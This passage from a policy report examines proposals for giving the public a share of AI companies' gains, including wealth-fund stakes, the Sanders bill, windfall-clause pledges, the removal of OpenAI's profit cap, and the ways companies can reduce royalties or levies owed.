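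OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth AI brings. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that the company offered to start the fund with 1 to 5 percent of its own shares, so that taxpayers would not have to pay, and had discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year. TechNews (2026), a Taiwanese news site, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other executives suggested that every US AI company give 5 percent. The July reports described talks but no agreement.

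At OpenAI's June valuation of $850 billion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million US residents. If the fund paid out 5 percent of its value a year, each person would get about $6. The offer would matter to household incomes only if OpenAI became many times more valuable or if other companies made similar gifts.

Anthropic has also suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. As of July, it had not discussed a government stake with the White House, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). In October, it instead committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). The board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline.

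How much that could add depends on how Anthropic counts the increases. Suppose the company becomes ten times as valuable as the baseline. If each step is half the baseline, there are 18 steps and the fund could grow to 41 percent of the shares. If each step is 50 percent above the last, there are only five, and the fund could grow to 15 percent. In either case Anthropic owns the fund, so the public has no claim on the shares until the fund gives away money or stock.

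Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX and the AI developer xAI, promised one SpaceX share to every child in America next year, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). Families could sell their shares, so a gift like this doesn't give the public a lasting claim.

Senator Sanders's bill, introduced on 18 June, is far larger and doesn't need the companies' consent. His summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* describes a one-time tax of 50 percent of a company's stock, payable within 90 days. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in sales from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. Those with other businesses would have to separate them from AI, so that the public owned half of the AI business and none of the others.

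The company in the earlier example would have to issue 900 million new shares to give the public half ownership. Issuing half as many new shares as already exist would give the public only a third. The summary describes the tax as 50 percent of "all outstanding equity interests", so the final text would need to specify which calculation applies.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The fund would pay out 5 percent of its value a year, or $350 billion, about $1,030 per resident. The office also lists health care, education and housing among the fund's possible uses, but cash payments of that size would use up the whole payout at first. Many of the companies pay little or no dividend, so the fund would have to sell shares, press the companies to pay more, or both. The $7 trillion estimate assumes that the companies keep their June valuations after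 half their shares go to the fund. The chip companies Intel, Arm and Marvell have together lost about $890 billion in market value since their June records.

| Arrangement | Share of the company | Who holds it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel swap | 9.9% | US government | Agreed in August 2025; lawsuit pending |
| OpenAI's offer | 1–5% | Proposed public wealth fund | Still under discussion in July |
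| Anthropic's fund | 5%, possibly rising | A company Anthropic owns | Announced in October, subject to stockholder approval |
| Sanders bill | 50% | Federal fund run by a commission | Introduced in June |

The Sanders bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, and the senator would then have to introduce it again.

### Equity as insurance

Korinek and Lockwood support public shareholdings mainly because nobody knows how far AI will advance. Governments rely heavily on wage taxes and tax capital income lightly, so they would lose revenue in the scenario in which shares gained most.

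Their production formula shows how large the stake would have to be. If the state taxes wages at rate t and owns a share s of all capital, its revenue as a share of output, before allowing for depreciation, is

t(1 − α) + sα,

where α is again the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. In the earlier example of a 30 percent wage tax, revenue fell from 18 percent of output to 3 percent as α rose from 0.4 to 0.9. If the state also owns 10 percent of the capital, revenue falls only from 22 percent to 12 percent. If it owns 30 percent, revenue is 30 percent of output whatever happens to wages. The insurance is complete only when the state's share of capital equals its wage tax rate, and 5 percent of a few AI developers is nowhere near that.

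The formula also counts all capital, while most of the proposals cover only AI companies. If competition made AI cheap, most of the gain could go to the companies that replaced their workers, and AI shares would then do badly just as workers needed the money. A fund holding shares across the whole economy would be better insurance, but it would gain less if a few developers captured most of the profit.

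In Korinek and Lockwood's model of an economy without labour, the state would ideally take all the capital at the start, manage it well and share the returns equally. They reject this in practice as expropriation. Buying shares gradually with tax revenue avoids the seizure, but the state then can't spend that money on anything else or return it to taxpayers.

### A regulator that owns shares

A state that owns 5 percent of an $850 billion company would lose $425 million if a safety rule lowered the company's value by 1 percent. Officials might therefore write weaker rules or protect the company from competitors. Zuckerman suspects this is part of the attraction for the developers, who may want insurance against regulation and Chinese competition.

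Owning shares in AI companies may influence the government more than taxing their profits does. In principle, the 21 percent federal tax on company profits resembles a shareholding and should matter more to the Treasury than 5 percent of the shares. But future tax receipts have no daily price, and Trump's remarks about Intel suggest that presidents pay attention to a stake they can boast about. Norway reduces the conflict between owning companies and regulating them by investing its oil fund only abroad, in companies it doesn't regulate, and by limiting the fund to 10 percent of any listed company's voting shares.

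A public fund that owned half of every large AI company would gain nothing when one developer took profit from another, but it would gain if both raised their prices. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2018) estimated that US airline fares were 3 to 7 percent higher because the same investors owned shares in competing airlines, though other economists dispute the estimate. The Sanders bill would require commissioners to promote fair competition, but the payments to households would depend on share prices.

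The seven commissioners would use their votes to block decisions they thought harmful. The president would nominate them from a list supplied by Congress. No more than four could belong to one party, and one seat would go to an expert in AI safety. Sanders regards this control as a separate purpose of the bill, so non-voting shares would not satisfy him. But non-voting shares would work just as well for sharing a windfall and would leave less room for political interference.

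That interference is a risk even when the state holds no votes. In *The Politics of Government Investment*, Duchin and Sosyura (2012) found that politically connected banks were more likely to get money in the 2008 US bank rescue than similar banks without connections, and that the government's investments in them performed worse. The government's promise to vote with Intel's board did nothing to limit the pressure that came before the deal.

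### Volatility, flight and expropriation

Intel's fall also shows the risk of depending on a few companies whose shares tend to fall together. By early November, Arm had fallen 60 percent and Marvell 55 percent from their June records. If the Sanders fund fell by 60 percent, its annual payment would drop from about $1,030 to $410 per person. The senator's office says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true in the sense that the government would have put in no money, but people who had come to rely on the payment would still lose most of it.

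A fund can spread a fall in payments over several years. Alaska bases withdrawals from its oil fund on the fund's average value over five years. Under the same method, a fund worth $7 trillion for four years and $2.8 trillion in the fifth would make a payment of about $910. If share prices stayed low, the payment would keep falling for another four years.

Investors may also move abroad or stop funding new companies. The Sanders bill would tax a company that moved if it was still managed from the United States or if most of its shareholders stayed the same, but those rules wouldn't apply to a founder who starts abroad. Although the tax is "one-time", each new company would owe it on reaching $200 million of sales. In the earlier example of a $1.5 billion attempt with a 2 percent chance of a $100 billion payoff, investors would get back only $1 billion on average after the tax, so they wouldn't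 fund it.

Owners would also fight the tax in court. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. It also requires "direct" taxes other than income taxes to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls its measure an excise tax, which might help the government with the second rule, but judges would still have to decide whether taking half of a company's shares counts as a tax at all.

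A smaller stake with terms fixed before the investment would weaken most of these objections, especially if the state paid its share of the costs. But the state would then collect much less from companies that are already rich.

### What earlier stakes returned

The US bank rescue of 2008 is the usual example of a profitable public stake. The Treasury put about $205 billion into 707 banks, mostly by buying preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote. Preferred shares gain little value when a bank prospers, so Congress also required the Treasury to take warrants. The warrants brought in about $8 billion of the program's roughly $22 billion profit.

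The warrants mattered most for the strongest banks. Goldman Sachs repaid its $10 billion in 2009 after paying $318 million in dividends, then bought back its warrants for $1.1 billion. Smaller banks' warrants were harder to price. A panel Congress had set up to oversee the rescue estimated that the first 11 banks to buy back their warrants paid only about 66 percent of what the warrants were worth. The Treasury later auctioned many warrants instead, including JPMorgan's for about $950 million.

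The same panel had estimated in early 2009 that the Treasury got about $66 of assets for every $100 it spent in its largest deals. The later profit came from the banks' recovery, which the rescue helped bring about, and doesn't prove that the original terms were fair to taxpayers.

| Public stake | Money in | Money back |
|---|---|---|
| US banks, from 2008 | $205 billion | $227 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, US mortgage companies, to 2019 | $191 billion | About $300 billion |
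| General Motors, 2008–2013 | $49.5 billion | $39 billion |
| Royal Bank of Scotland, 2008–2025 | £45.5 billion | £35 billion |

These sums are not adjusted for inflation. Governments made all four investments to prevent a collapse, often at a price no private investor would have paid, so the losses on General Motors and the Royal Bank of Scotland are weak evidence of how an investment in a healthy company would perform. The profit on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac came partly from a 2012 change in terms, which replaced the Treasury's fixed 10 percent dividend with nearly all the companies' profits. Private shareholders spent years suing over the change.

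A government can also lose a windfall through an early-repayment clause. The US Department of Energy lent the carmaker Tesla $465 million in 2010 and received warrants on about 3.1 million shares at roughly $8 each. The warrants covered fewer shares if Tesla repaid early, and Tesla repaid the whole loan in 2013, years before the government could exercise them. After later share splits, the same shares would have been worth about $16 billion at the end of 2021. Such a clause works much like a cap, since the most successful companies can best afford to repay early.

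Israel deliberately gave up most of the profit from its public venture capital investments. In 1993 its government started Yozma, which put $80 million into ten private venture capital funds and gave the private investors an option to buy the state's share within five years for roughly what the state had paid plus interest. Investors in eight of the funds did so. The option helped to attract experienced foreign investors and build an Israeli venture capital industry.

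*The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compares start-ups in many countries. Those with both government and private venture capital raised more money than those with private backers alone, and were more likely to go public or be acquired. Start-ups with only government backers raised the least. Private investors may have joined the better companies, but the pattern favours states investing alongside private investors rather than alone.

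### Equity or a royalty

A 5 percent stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.5 billion at the company's June valuation, but the state would receive no cash until OpenAI paid a dividend or the state sold its shares. A 5 percent royalty on sales would bring in about $2.5 billion a year at OpenAI's September sales pace. At that rate, the state would need about 17 years to collect as much as the shares are worth, but it would keep what it had collected even if OpenAI later failed.

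Shares cover everything a company does. If OpenAI moved into medicines or robots, a shareholder would own part of the new business, while a royalty on sales of ChatGPT would not cover it. Shares also gain value as soon as investors expect a windfall, and a buyer of the whole company has to pay for them. Shares can also carry votes, which matter to people who want a say in how the company behaves as well as a share of its money.

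A royalty on sales gives the state no ownership stake to manage or take credit for. New share issues don't dilute it, and a company can't postpone it by reinvesting all its profit. Above all, the state doesn't have to know what the company is worth. OpenAI's $850 billion valuation is based on what investors paid for a small part of the company, and a public fund would learn whether its own shares were worth that price only when it tried to sell them. To collect a royalty, the state needs sales figures, which companies already have to prepare for their accounts.

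## Pledges to give away extreme profits

A windfall pledge is a company's voluntary promise to share its extreme profits, whereas a state has to buy, bargain for or take shares in an AI company. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that a company could keep its profit up to, say, a trillion dollars a year and pledge to share anything above that among all of humanity. He thought the promise would cost almost nothing, because hardly any company could expect to earn so much.

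### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) turned this suggestion into an outline for a contract between the company and a "distributor", an organisation that would receive the money and spend it to benefit people everywhere. OpenAI helped fund the paper and employed O'Keefe when it came out.

The payment depends on the company's yearly profit before tax as a share of world output, because a fixed sum such as a trillion dollars might be ordinary in a much larger economy. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the schedule below as an illustration rather than a firm proposal. The dollar amounts are based on the IMF's projection of $126.3 trillion in world output for 2026 (*World Economic Outlook*, 2026).

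| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in 2026 dollars | Rate on profit in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $126 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | $126 billion to $1.26 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.26 trillion to $12.6 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12.6 trillion | 50% |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its band. A company whose profit equals 2 percent of world output owes nothing on profit up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profit between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 20 percent on the rest. That adds up to 0.209 percent of world output, or about a tenth of its profit. The 1 percent band gets companies making small payments early, and a company that has made them for years will find it harder to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.

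Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, has signed no such clause and so owes nothing, but its profits can show what the schedule would require. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its net income for the quarter to 25 October as $65.3 billion. Four such quarters would make $261.2 billion, or 0.21 percent of world output. After the exempt $126.3 billion, 1 percent of the remaining $134.9 billion is $1.35 billion a year, about half a percent of the profit. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders that quarter, more than 80 times what it would pay per quarter under the schedule.

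The schedule uses profit before tax, but net income is profit after tax. Operating income, which Nvidia reports as $77.5 billion for the quarter, is closer to profit before tax and would bring the payment to $1.84 billion a year. How the contract measures world output matters more. At purchasing power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, the IMF's figure would be $222.8 trillion and the payment on Nvidia's net income would fall to $0.38 billion.

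The windfall company from earlier sections, with $400 billion of profit over ten years, would pay nothing, since $40 billion a year is far below the first threshold. The 25 percent levy on excess profit would collect $75 billion from it.

The schedule also raises much less if several companies share the profits. If AI profits reached 4.5 percent of world output, a single company earning all of it would owe about $895 billion a year. Five companies with equal shares would each stay below the 20 percent band and owe about $50 billion a year in total.

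Even so, extreme profits are less far-fetched than they were in 2020. O'Keefe and colleagues found that only one company, the oil producer Saudi Aramco, had profits large enough to reach the 1 percent band. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output. Nvidia's profit has roughly doubled in a year, and two more doublings would bring it to just over $1 trillion, close to the 20 percent band.

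### Why a company might sign

O'Keefe and colleagues estimate what signing the pledge would cost a company with a 1 percent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. With those earnings, it would owe $488 billion a year. Discounted to the present at 10 percent a year and multiplied by the 1 percent chance, this comes to about $650 million. They discount by multiplying by 0.9 for each year of delay, whereas the usual method, dividing by 1.1, gives about $1.1 billion. They compare their figure with the $447 million given away in 2015 by the drug company Gilead Sciences, that year's largest corporate donor. This makes the pledge look more expensive than it is, because it compares the cost of all future payments with a single year of giving.

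A company that makes such a pledge might gain goodwill among customers, recruit more easily, and face less risk of hostile taxes or seizure. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38 percent lower wages than those with a poor one. AI researchers probably would not accept a pay cut close to that size because their employer has promised a payment that may never come due.

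The political motive is more convincing and has a precedent. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from uranium for the first atomic bombs that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor refused, not wanting to draw attention to the size of the profits.

Signing becomes less attractive as a windfall becomes more likely. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that companies should be more willing to sign when they are unlikely ever to pay, which is why they call the project urgent. The Israeli startups that expected a foreign buyer similarly avoided royalty grants.

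### Whether the promise would bind

O'Keefe began this work as an intern, when colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute asked whether directors could legally promise to give away their shareholders' profits. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Distributing the Benefits of AI via the Windfall Clause with Cullen O’Keefe* (2020), O'Keefe says the legal question is not "a particularly hard case" and treats whether signing is in a company's interest as a separate question.

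The analysis concentrates on Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated. Delaware law lets companies give to charity, and its courts defer to directors who reasonably believe that a gift will help the company. The gift must also be reasonable in size, and the courts use the federal limit on tax deductions for corporate donations, 10 percent of taxable income, as a guide. Under the illustrative schedule, payments would pass 10 percent of profit only when profit reached about 1.9 percent of world output, or $2.4 trillion.

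For larger payments, the argument is that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day the directors signed. In 2005, when investors valued the whole company at about $100 million, Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that were eventually worth more than $5 billion before tax. That looks like an absurd salary in hindsight, but it was probably a fair one when Facebook granted the options.

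A shareholder who disliked the pledge could sue on the company's behalf, but would probably have only three years from the signing to do so. In one Delaware case, shareholders challenged a ten-year shipping contract four years after the company signed it. They argued that each new payment was a new wrong, but the court held that the only possible wrong was agreeing to the contract. The shareholders' chance to object to a pledge would therefore probably have passed by the time a windfall arrived.

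The distributor could sue a company that refused to pay. If the distributor had taken on duties in return, such as running programmes and publicising the company's generosity, the clause would be an ordinary contract. Even if it had promised nothing, a court might enforce the clause, because American courts often enforce pledges to charity, although those in California and New York want evidence that somebody acted on the pledge.

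In the United States, a charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue its managers for misusing its money. That power usually belongs only to a state's attorney general, who has little incentive to use it. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving an outside body a contractual right to sue. They also sketch a "Windfall Trust" with every living person as a beneficiary entitled to hold the trustees to account.

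These rights matter because the parties to a contract can agree to change it. A distributor that the company had set up, or that relied on it for money, might accept a lower rate, as Microsoft accepted a cap on its share of OpenAI's revenue. The company would also be among the most powerful organisations in the world by then, and O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that it might bribe or outspend anyone trying to enforce the clause.

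### Could a pledge make AI safer?

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) proposes a different reason for companies to sign. It adds a pledge to an earlier model in which companies race to build a transformative AI system and only one can win.

Each company has a capability, which measures how fast it could go if it ignored safety. It chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone. If there is no disaster, a loser still gets a payoff that depends on its "enmity", e. An enmity of 0.5 means that losing to a rival is half as bad as a disaster.

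When companies know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the next company and e is the enmity between companies. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, leaving a 60 percent chance of disaster.

Now the winner has to give away a share τ of the prize. Let d be how much the companies dislike seeing money go to the chosen causes, on the same scale as enmity. The pledge makes losing less painful and lowers the effective enmity to

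e × (1 − τ) / (1 − dτ).

The table applies this to the same race with d at 0.2. The prize is worth 1 to a winner that keeps it all.

| Share pledged | Safety | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The leader does best by pledging about 65 percent of the prize. This is the smallest pledge that removes the danger entirely, so the leader no longer risks losing everything.

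Companies that sign before anyone knows who will lead would accept even a 100 percent pledge, provided they don't dislike the causes too much. In the standard case of Bova and colleagues, with two companies and moderate enmity, this dislike, d, can be as high as about 0.4. The limit rises when more companies compete or when they dislike one another more, because the race is then more dangerous and everyone gains more from avoiding it. The clause would take effect only if all the companies signed, so that none of them would wait for others to sign first.

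Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. That holds in a close race, but a leader bound by a 100 percent pledge has a payoff of 0.8 when d is 0.2, so it would rather withdraw if its lead would have allowed a safety level above 0.8 without the pledge. This happens 64 percent of the time in the standard case and 33 percent of the time with five companies instead of two. The leader is also the company that expects to pay.

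The model supports a much larger pledge than the illustrative schedule. When a company's profit equals 2 percent of world output, the schedule takes about a tenth of it, which raises safety in the example only from 0.40 to 0.44. The model also assumes that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that everyone trusts the winner to pay.

### Who controls the money

The online essay *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* disputes the model's assumption that winners and losers feel the same way about where the donations go. A chief executive who owns a tenth of a company can spend a tenth of its profit. If the company pledges half its profit, the executive's own share falls to a twentieth, but they may also direct the pledged half, as long as the spending counts as philanthropy. Many rich people care more about changing politics than about buying luxuries,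 and for them controlling the donations is nearly as good as owning the money.

The prize for winning would then grow. Losing would also hurt more, because rival executives, who often own shares across the stock market, would lose part of the profit to causes they may hate. In the model, if the winner values the donations as much as its own profit, and the losers dislike them as much as they dislike the winner's profit, the payoffs, and therefore the risk of disaster, are exactly the same as without a pledge.

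Readers of the essay replied that the board could supervise the spending, or that shareholders could direct it in proportion to their holdings. The author expected little from boards, since many founders hold shares with extra votes or fill the board with friends. Letting shareholders choose would weaken the executive's control over the spending, but shareholders who already give to charity could give less elsewhere.

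The reader who proposed involving shareholders also pointed out that every sketch by O'Keefe and colleagues sends the money to independent bodies. The author accepted this but replied that no company was known to have set up a binding trust, and that executives would have great freedom in designing one. The objection therefore applies to pledges that do not name a recipient. As a remedy, the essay proposes that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, for example by paying every person an equal amount in cash.

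### How investors would price a pledge

Pledging part of its windfall makes a company worth less to investors, though in 2020 the difference would have been too small to notice. International accounting rules don't require a company to disclose a possible payment if the chance of making it is remote.

The cost of a pledge is easier to see now that AI companies' share prices depend on enormous future profits. Suppose half of OpenAI's $850 billion valuation came from futures in which its profit reached 2 percent of world output. A pledge on the illustrative schedule would take a tenth of the profit in those futures, lowering the valuation by about 5 percent, or $44 billion. A rival without a pledge could then offer new investors better terms. O'Keefe and colleagues take this problem seriously because it would put the very companies willing to share at a disadvantage.

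One proposal is to pay the distributor in shares instead of cash. This probably doesn't help, because investors care about how much of the future profit is left for them, and a company can convert one form of payment into the other. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise it by selling shares, and one that owes shares can buy the same number back from other holders. Exempting shares issued after the pledge would protect new investors but gradually reduce the part of the windfall it covers. If a startup with 80 shares pledges half its windfall and then issues 10 exempt shares, the pledge covers 44 percent of the windfall. After several rounds of funding, it could cover almost nothing.

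Taxes make the pricing even harder. Because the schedule applies to profit before tax, a company in the top band that also faced a 60 percent profit tax would owe $1.10 on each extra dollar of profit if it could not deduct its donations. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the pledge, but not a poorly planned national one, so a company could still owe both the pledge and a heavy national tax. They suggest that an independent body could decide which taxes qualify.

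### What happened to OpenAI's cap

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind. In 2019 it was purely a nonprofit, and it set up a company to raise money from investors. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. According to press reports in 2023, the cap was to rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would have taken it above 600 times within ten years.

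In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop the cap and give everyone ordinary shares. Sam Altman said the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but no longer did now that there were many strong competitors. Removing the cap makes a difference only if one company does come to dominate, which is the case it was written for.

OpenAI also had a financial reason to restructure. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, which could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year. This condition is better evidence of how investors price a limit on their gains than any model is.

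The restructuring took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received a warrant for an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation said it would spend $25 billion on health research and on protecting society from the risks of AI.

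The foundation exchanged a claim on the largest outcomes for a share of all outcomes. The table is based on an assumed total of $1 trillion for the caps of all the investors and employees, since the real total isn't public. It leaves out the warrant.

| Total paid out over OpenAI's life | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Foundation's 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | 0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | 0 | $260 billion |
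| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The foundation does better with its shares if the total stays below about $1.35 trillion, but much worse in a true windfall unless the warrant is very large. Shares are also more dependable, since a nonprofit can sell them long before any cap is reached.

The people best placed to defend the cap had other interests, since investors gained from its removal and OpenAI needed their money. The public had no contract to enforce. The attorneys general of Delaware and California examined the restructuring plan, negotiated conditions and let it proceed. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so the concern raised in the essay about who directs the money applies here too.

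### Other pledges by AI companies and founders

Some founders have promised more than any windfall clause would require of them. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company would match. These pledges apply even if Anthropic's profits never reach a set percentage of world output. But the founders' pledge covers only what they own. If they together held a tenth of the company, it would amount to 8 percent of the company. Each founder would also choose where the money went.

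Altman signed the Giving Pledge in 2024. Its signatories, mostly billionaires, promise to give away more than half their wealth, but nobody can sue them if they don't. The Founders Pledge, which asks entrepreneurs to donate a percentage of what they earn from selling their shares, is legally binding.

Companies have kept smaller promises. Before Google listed its shares in 2004, it said it would contribute about 1 percent of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it followed through the next year, while the sum was small and the publicity was fresh. A windfall pledge might come due decades later, under managers who had no part in making it.

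OpenAI's offer to give shares to a public fund and Anthropic's new Public Benefit Fund both avoid that delay by handing over equity early. Anthropic's fund comes closest to a windfall clause because its share of the company can rise with the company's value. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a schedule based on market value especially promising, since managers can't understate the share price without angering shareholders. But Anthropic's board can choose whether to add shares as the company grows, while a windfall clause would require it to.

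## How companies can shrink or escape a claim

A company legally bound to share its gains can often arrange its business to owe less, and most of the methods are legal. The most effective one depends on what the claim is calculated from, since hiding profit does not reduce a royalty on sales.

### Shrinking the sales a royalty covers

A royalty attached to a grant usually covers one product, so the company can claim that its later products are unrelated. A drug keeps the same formula for decades, but an AI developer replaces its leading model every few months. The new model may benefit from the old one's training data, software and failed experiments without containing any part of it. The agency that funded the old model would have to prove the connection using records that only the company holds.

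The company can also reduce what it owes by bundling the product with something else. Suppose it sells an AI assistant for $20 a month and office software for $40, and owes a 5 percent royalty on the assistant, or $1. It then sells both together for $50. If it divides that price in proportion to the separate prices, the assistant accounts for $16.67 and the royalty falls to 83 cents. If it stops selling the assistant separately and attributes the full $50 to the office software, it owes nothing. Even a company acting in good faith would find it hard to estimate the price of a product it sells only in a bundle. In its audit of Microsoft's 2026 accounts, Deloitte lists the pricing of products that Microsoft doesn't sell separately among the matters needing significant judgement.

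A company can reduce what it owes by selling through an affiliate if the royalty applies only to the company's own income. Under a 5% royalty, a company that sells a $100 service to its affiliate for $60 owes $3 instead of $5. Israel's statute prevents this by counting the affiliate's income too. But AI developers often sell through cloud companies that own part of them without controlling them, so a rule about affiliates may not apply. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and distribute its models, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*.

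Anthropic counts everything customers pay through these partners as revenue. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) cites a source familiar with Anthropic's finances who said that counting only the company's own share would reduce its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. A leaked OpenAI memo described by Gizmodo put the overstatement at about $8 billion out of $30 billion, or 27 percent. OpenAI is a rival, so its estimate deserves more suspicion. On revenue of $65 billion a year, counting only Anthropic's share would reduce a 5 percent royalty by between $195 million and $870 million.

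Under the accounting rules, the treatment depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. A developer that owed a royalty on its reported revenue would have a reason to rewrite its contracts so that the cloud company counted as the seller.

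A company can also shrink a claim by taking payment in something other than cash. If a customer pays $600 million in cash and $400 million in computing credits or shares for $1 billion of model access, a 5 percent royalty on cash receipts brings in $30 million instead of $50 million. The royalty contract can count credits and shares at their market value, but then the agency has to value shares that nobody trades.

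### Underpaid oil and gas royalties

Oil and gas from US federal land should be much easier to charge for, because companies can meter what they pump and published prices show roughly what it is worth. Companies paid $74 billion in royalties on about $600 billion of sales between 2012 and 2022, according to GAO's *Federal Oil and Gas Royalties* (2024). The government's audits and shorter reviews brought in about $600 million more, equal to 0.8 percent of those royalties. Audits found underpayment in 57 percent of cases and overpayment in 3 percent. The median audit recovered about $49,000 and the average audit $467,000, so a few large cases supplied most of the money.

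The total underpayment is unknown. The royalty office checked only 44 percent of the companies over those 11 years, and the number of audits fell from 136 in 2012 to 51 in 2022. Its last estimate of the shortfall was about $100 million a year, for 2010 and 2011. The last audit it recorded as random was in 2011, on royalties from 2003, and without random audits nobody can estimate how much the companies that are never audited underpay.

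Legal deductions cost the government far more than the underpayments it found. Companies deducted about $5.5 billion for transport and processing, nine times what the government recovered through checks. Where the royalty was 12.5 percent, deductions lowered the effective rate to 10 percent on offshore gas but only to 12.2 percent on onshore oil. Gas usually needs more processing before it reaches the customer, which gives companies more costs to deduct. Similarly, an AI model that reaches customers through a cloud company and an office package could give companies more costs to deduct.

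Companies can also shrink a claim by revising their own reports. Corrections lowered the royalties first reported for 2014 to 2024 by 2.8 percent, from about $96 billion to $93 billion, according to GAO's *Oil and Gas Royalties* (2025). Many of these corrections are probably honest, but companies don't have to send supporting documents. They have six years to make a correction, and the government has seven years from the original due date to check the payment. A company that waits until the end of the sixth year leaves officials one year for an audit they aim to finish in 18 months. The royalty office suggested in 2011 that Congress give companies only three years, but Congress hasn't changed the law. An agency writing an AI royalty contract could avoid this problem by setting a short deadline for corrections.

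### Moving profit away from a levy

The simplest way to reduce taxable profit is to spend more. A company that faces a 21 percent profit tax plus a 25 percent levy gives up only 54 cents of after-tax profit when it spends a dollar on a private jet. A company can also deduct costs sooner. If it spreads the cost of $60 billion of servers over three years instead of six, it reports $10 billion less profit in each of the first three years and $10 billion more in each of the next three. If the levy expires after three years, the company avoids it on $30 billion of profit.

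Payments to a foreign affiliate can remove much more. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion of AI services a year to customers at home and earns a profit of $10 billion. It transfers ownership of its models to an affiliate in a country that taxes profit at 5 percent, then pays the affiliate a licence fee of $8 billion a year to use them. Its revenue is still $40 billion, but its taxable profit at home falls to $2 billion. The group's total profit before tax is unchanged.

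| Claim | Without the licence fee | With the licence fee |
|---|---|---|
| 21% tax on profit | $2.1 billion | $0.42 billion |
| 25% levy on profit above 10% of revenue | $1.5 billion | 0 |
| 5% royalty on sales | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 5% of the shares in the whole group | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 5% of the shares in the home company only | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |

The shareholdings count as 5 percent of profit before tax. The group saves $2.78 billion a year after paying $0.4 billion of tax abroad. It owes no levy because the remaining profit is below the $4 billion threshold. A state that holds shares needs them in the group's ultimate parent company, because the local company's profit can move abroad as easily as its tax base.

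Gidron, Wier and Zucman describe two other common methods in *Global profit shifting, 1975–2023*. Affiliates in high-tax countries can buy from affiliates in low-tax countries at inflated prices, or borrow from them at high interest. The arm's-length principle in tax law is meant to prevent all of these methods by requiring affiliates to charge one another what unrelated companies would. But developers almost never sell their best models outright to unrelated companies, so a tax office has little to compare an $8 billion fee with.

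A company can move a windfall abroad even by selling at a fair price. Suppose a laboratory has built a system with a 2 percent chance of earning $100 billion. The system is worth about $2 billion, so a foreign affiliate can buy it for that amount without underpaying. If the system succeeds, the affiliate earns $98 billion of profit abroad. The home country would lose little on average if companies sold every system this way, because it would also tax the $2 billion paid for each system that failed. But a company knows its odds better than the tax office does, and it will most want to transfer the systems it expects to succeed.

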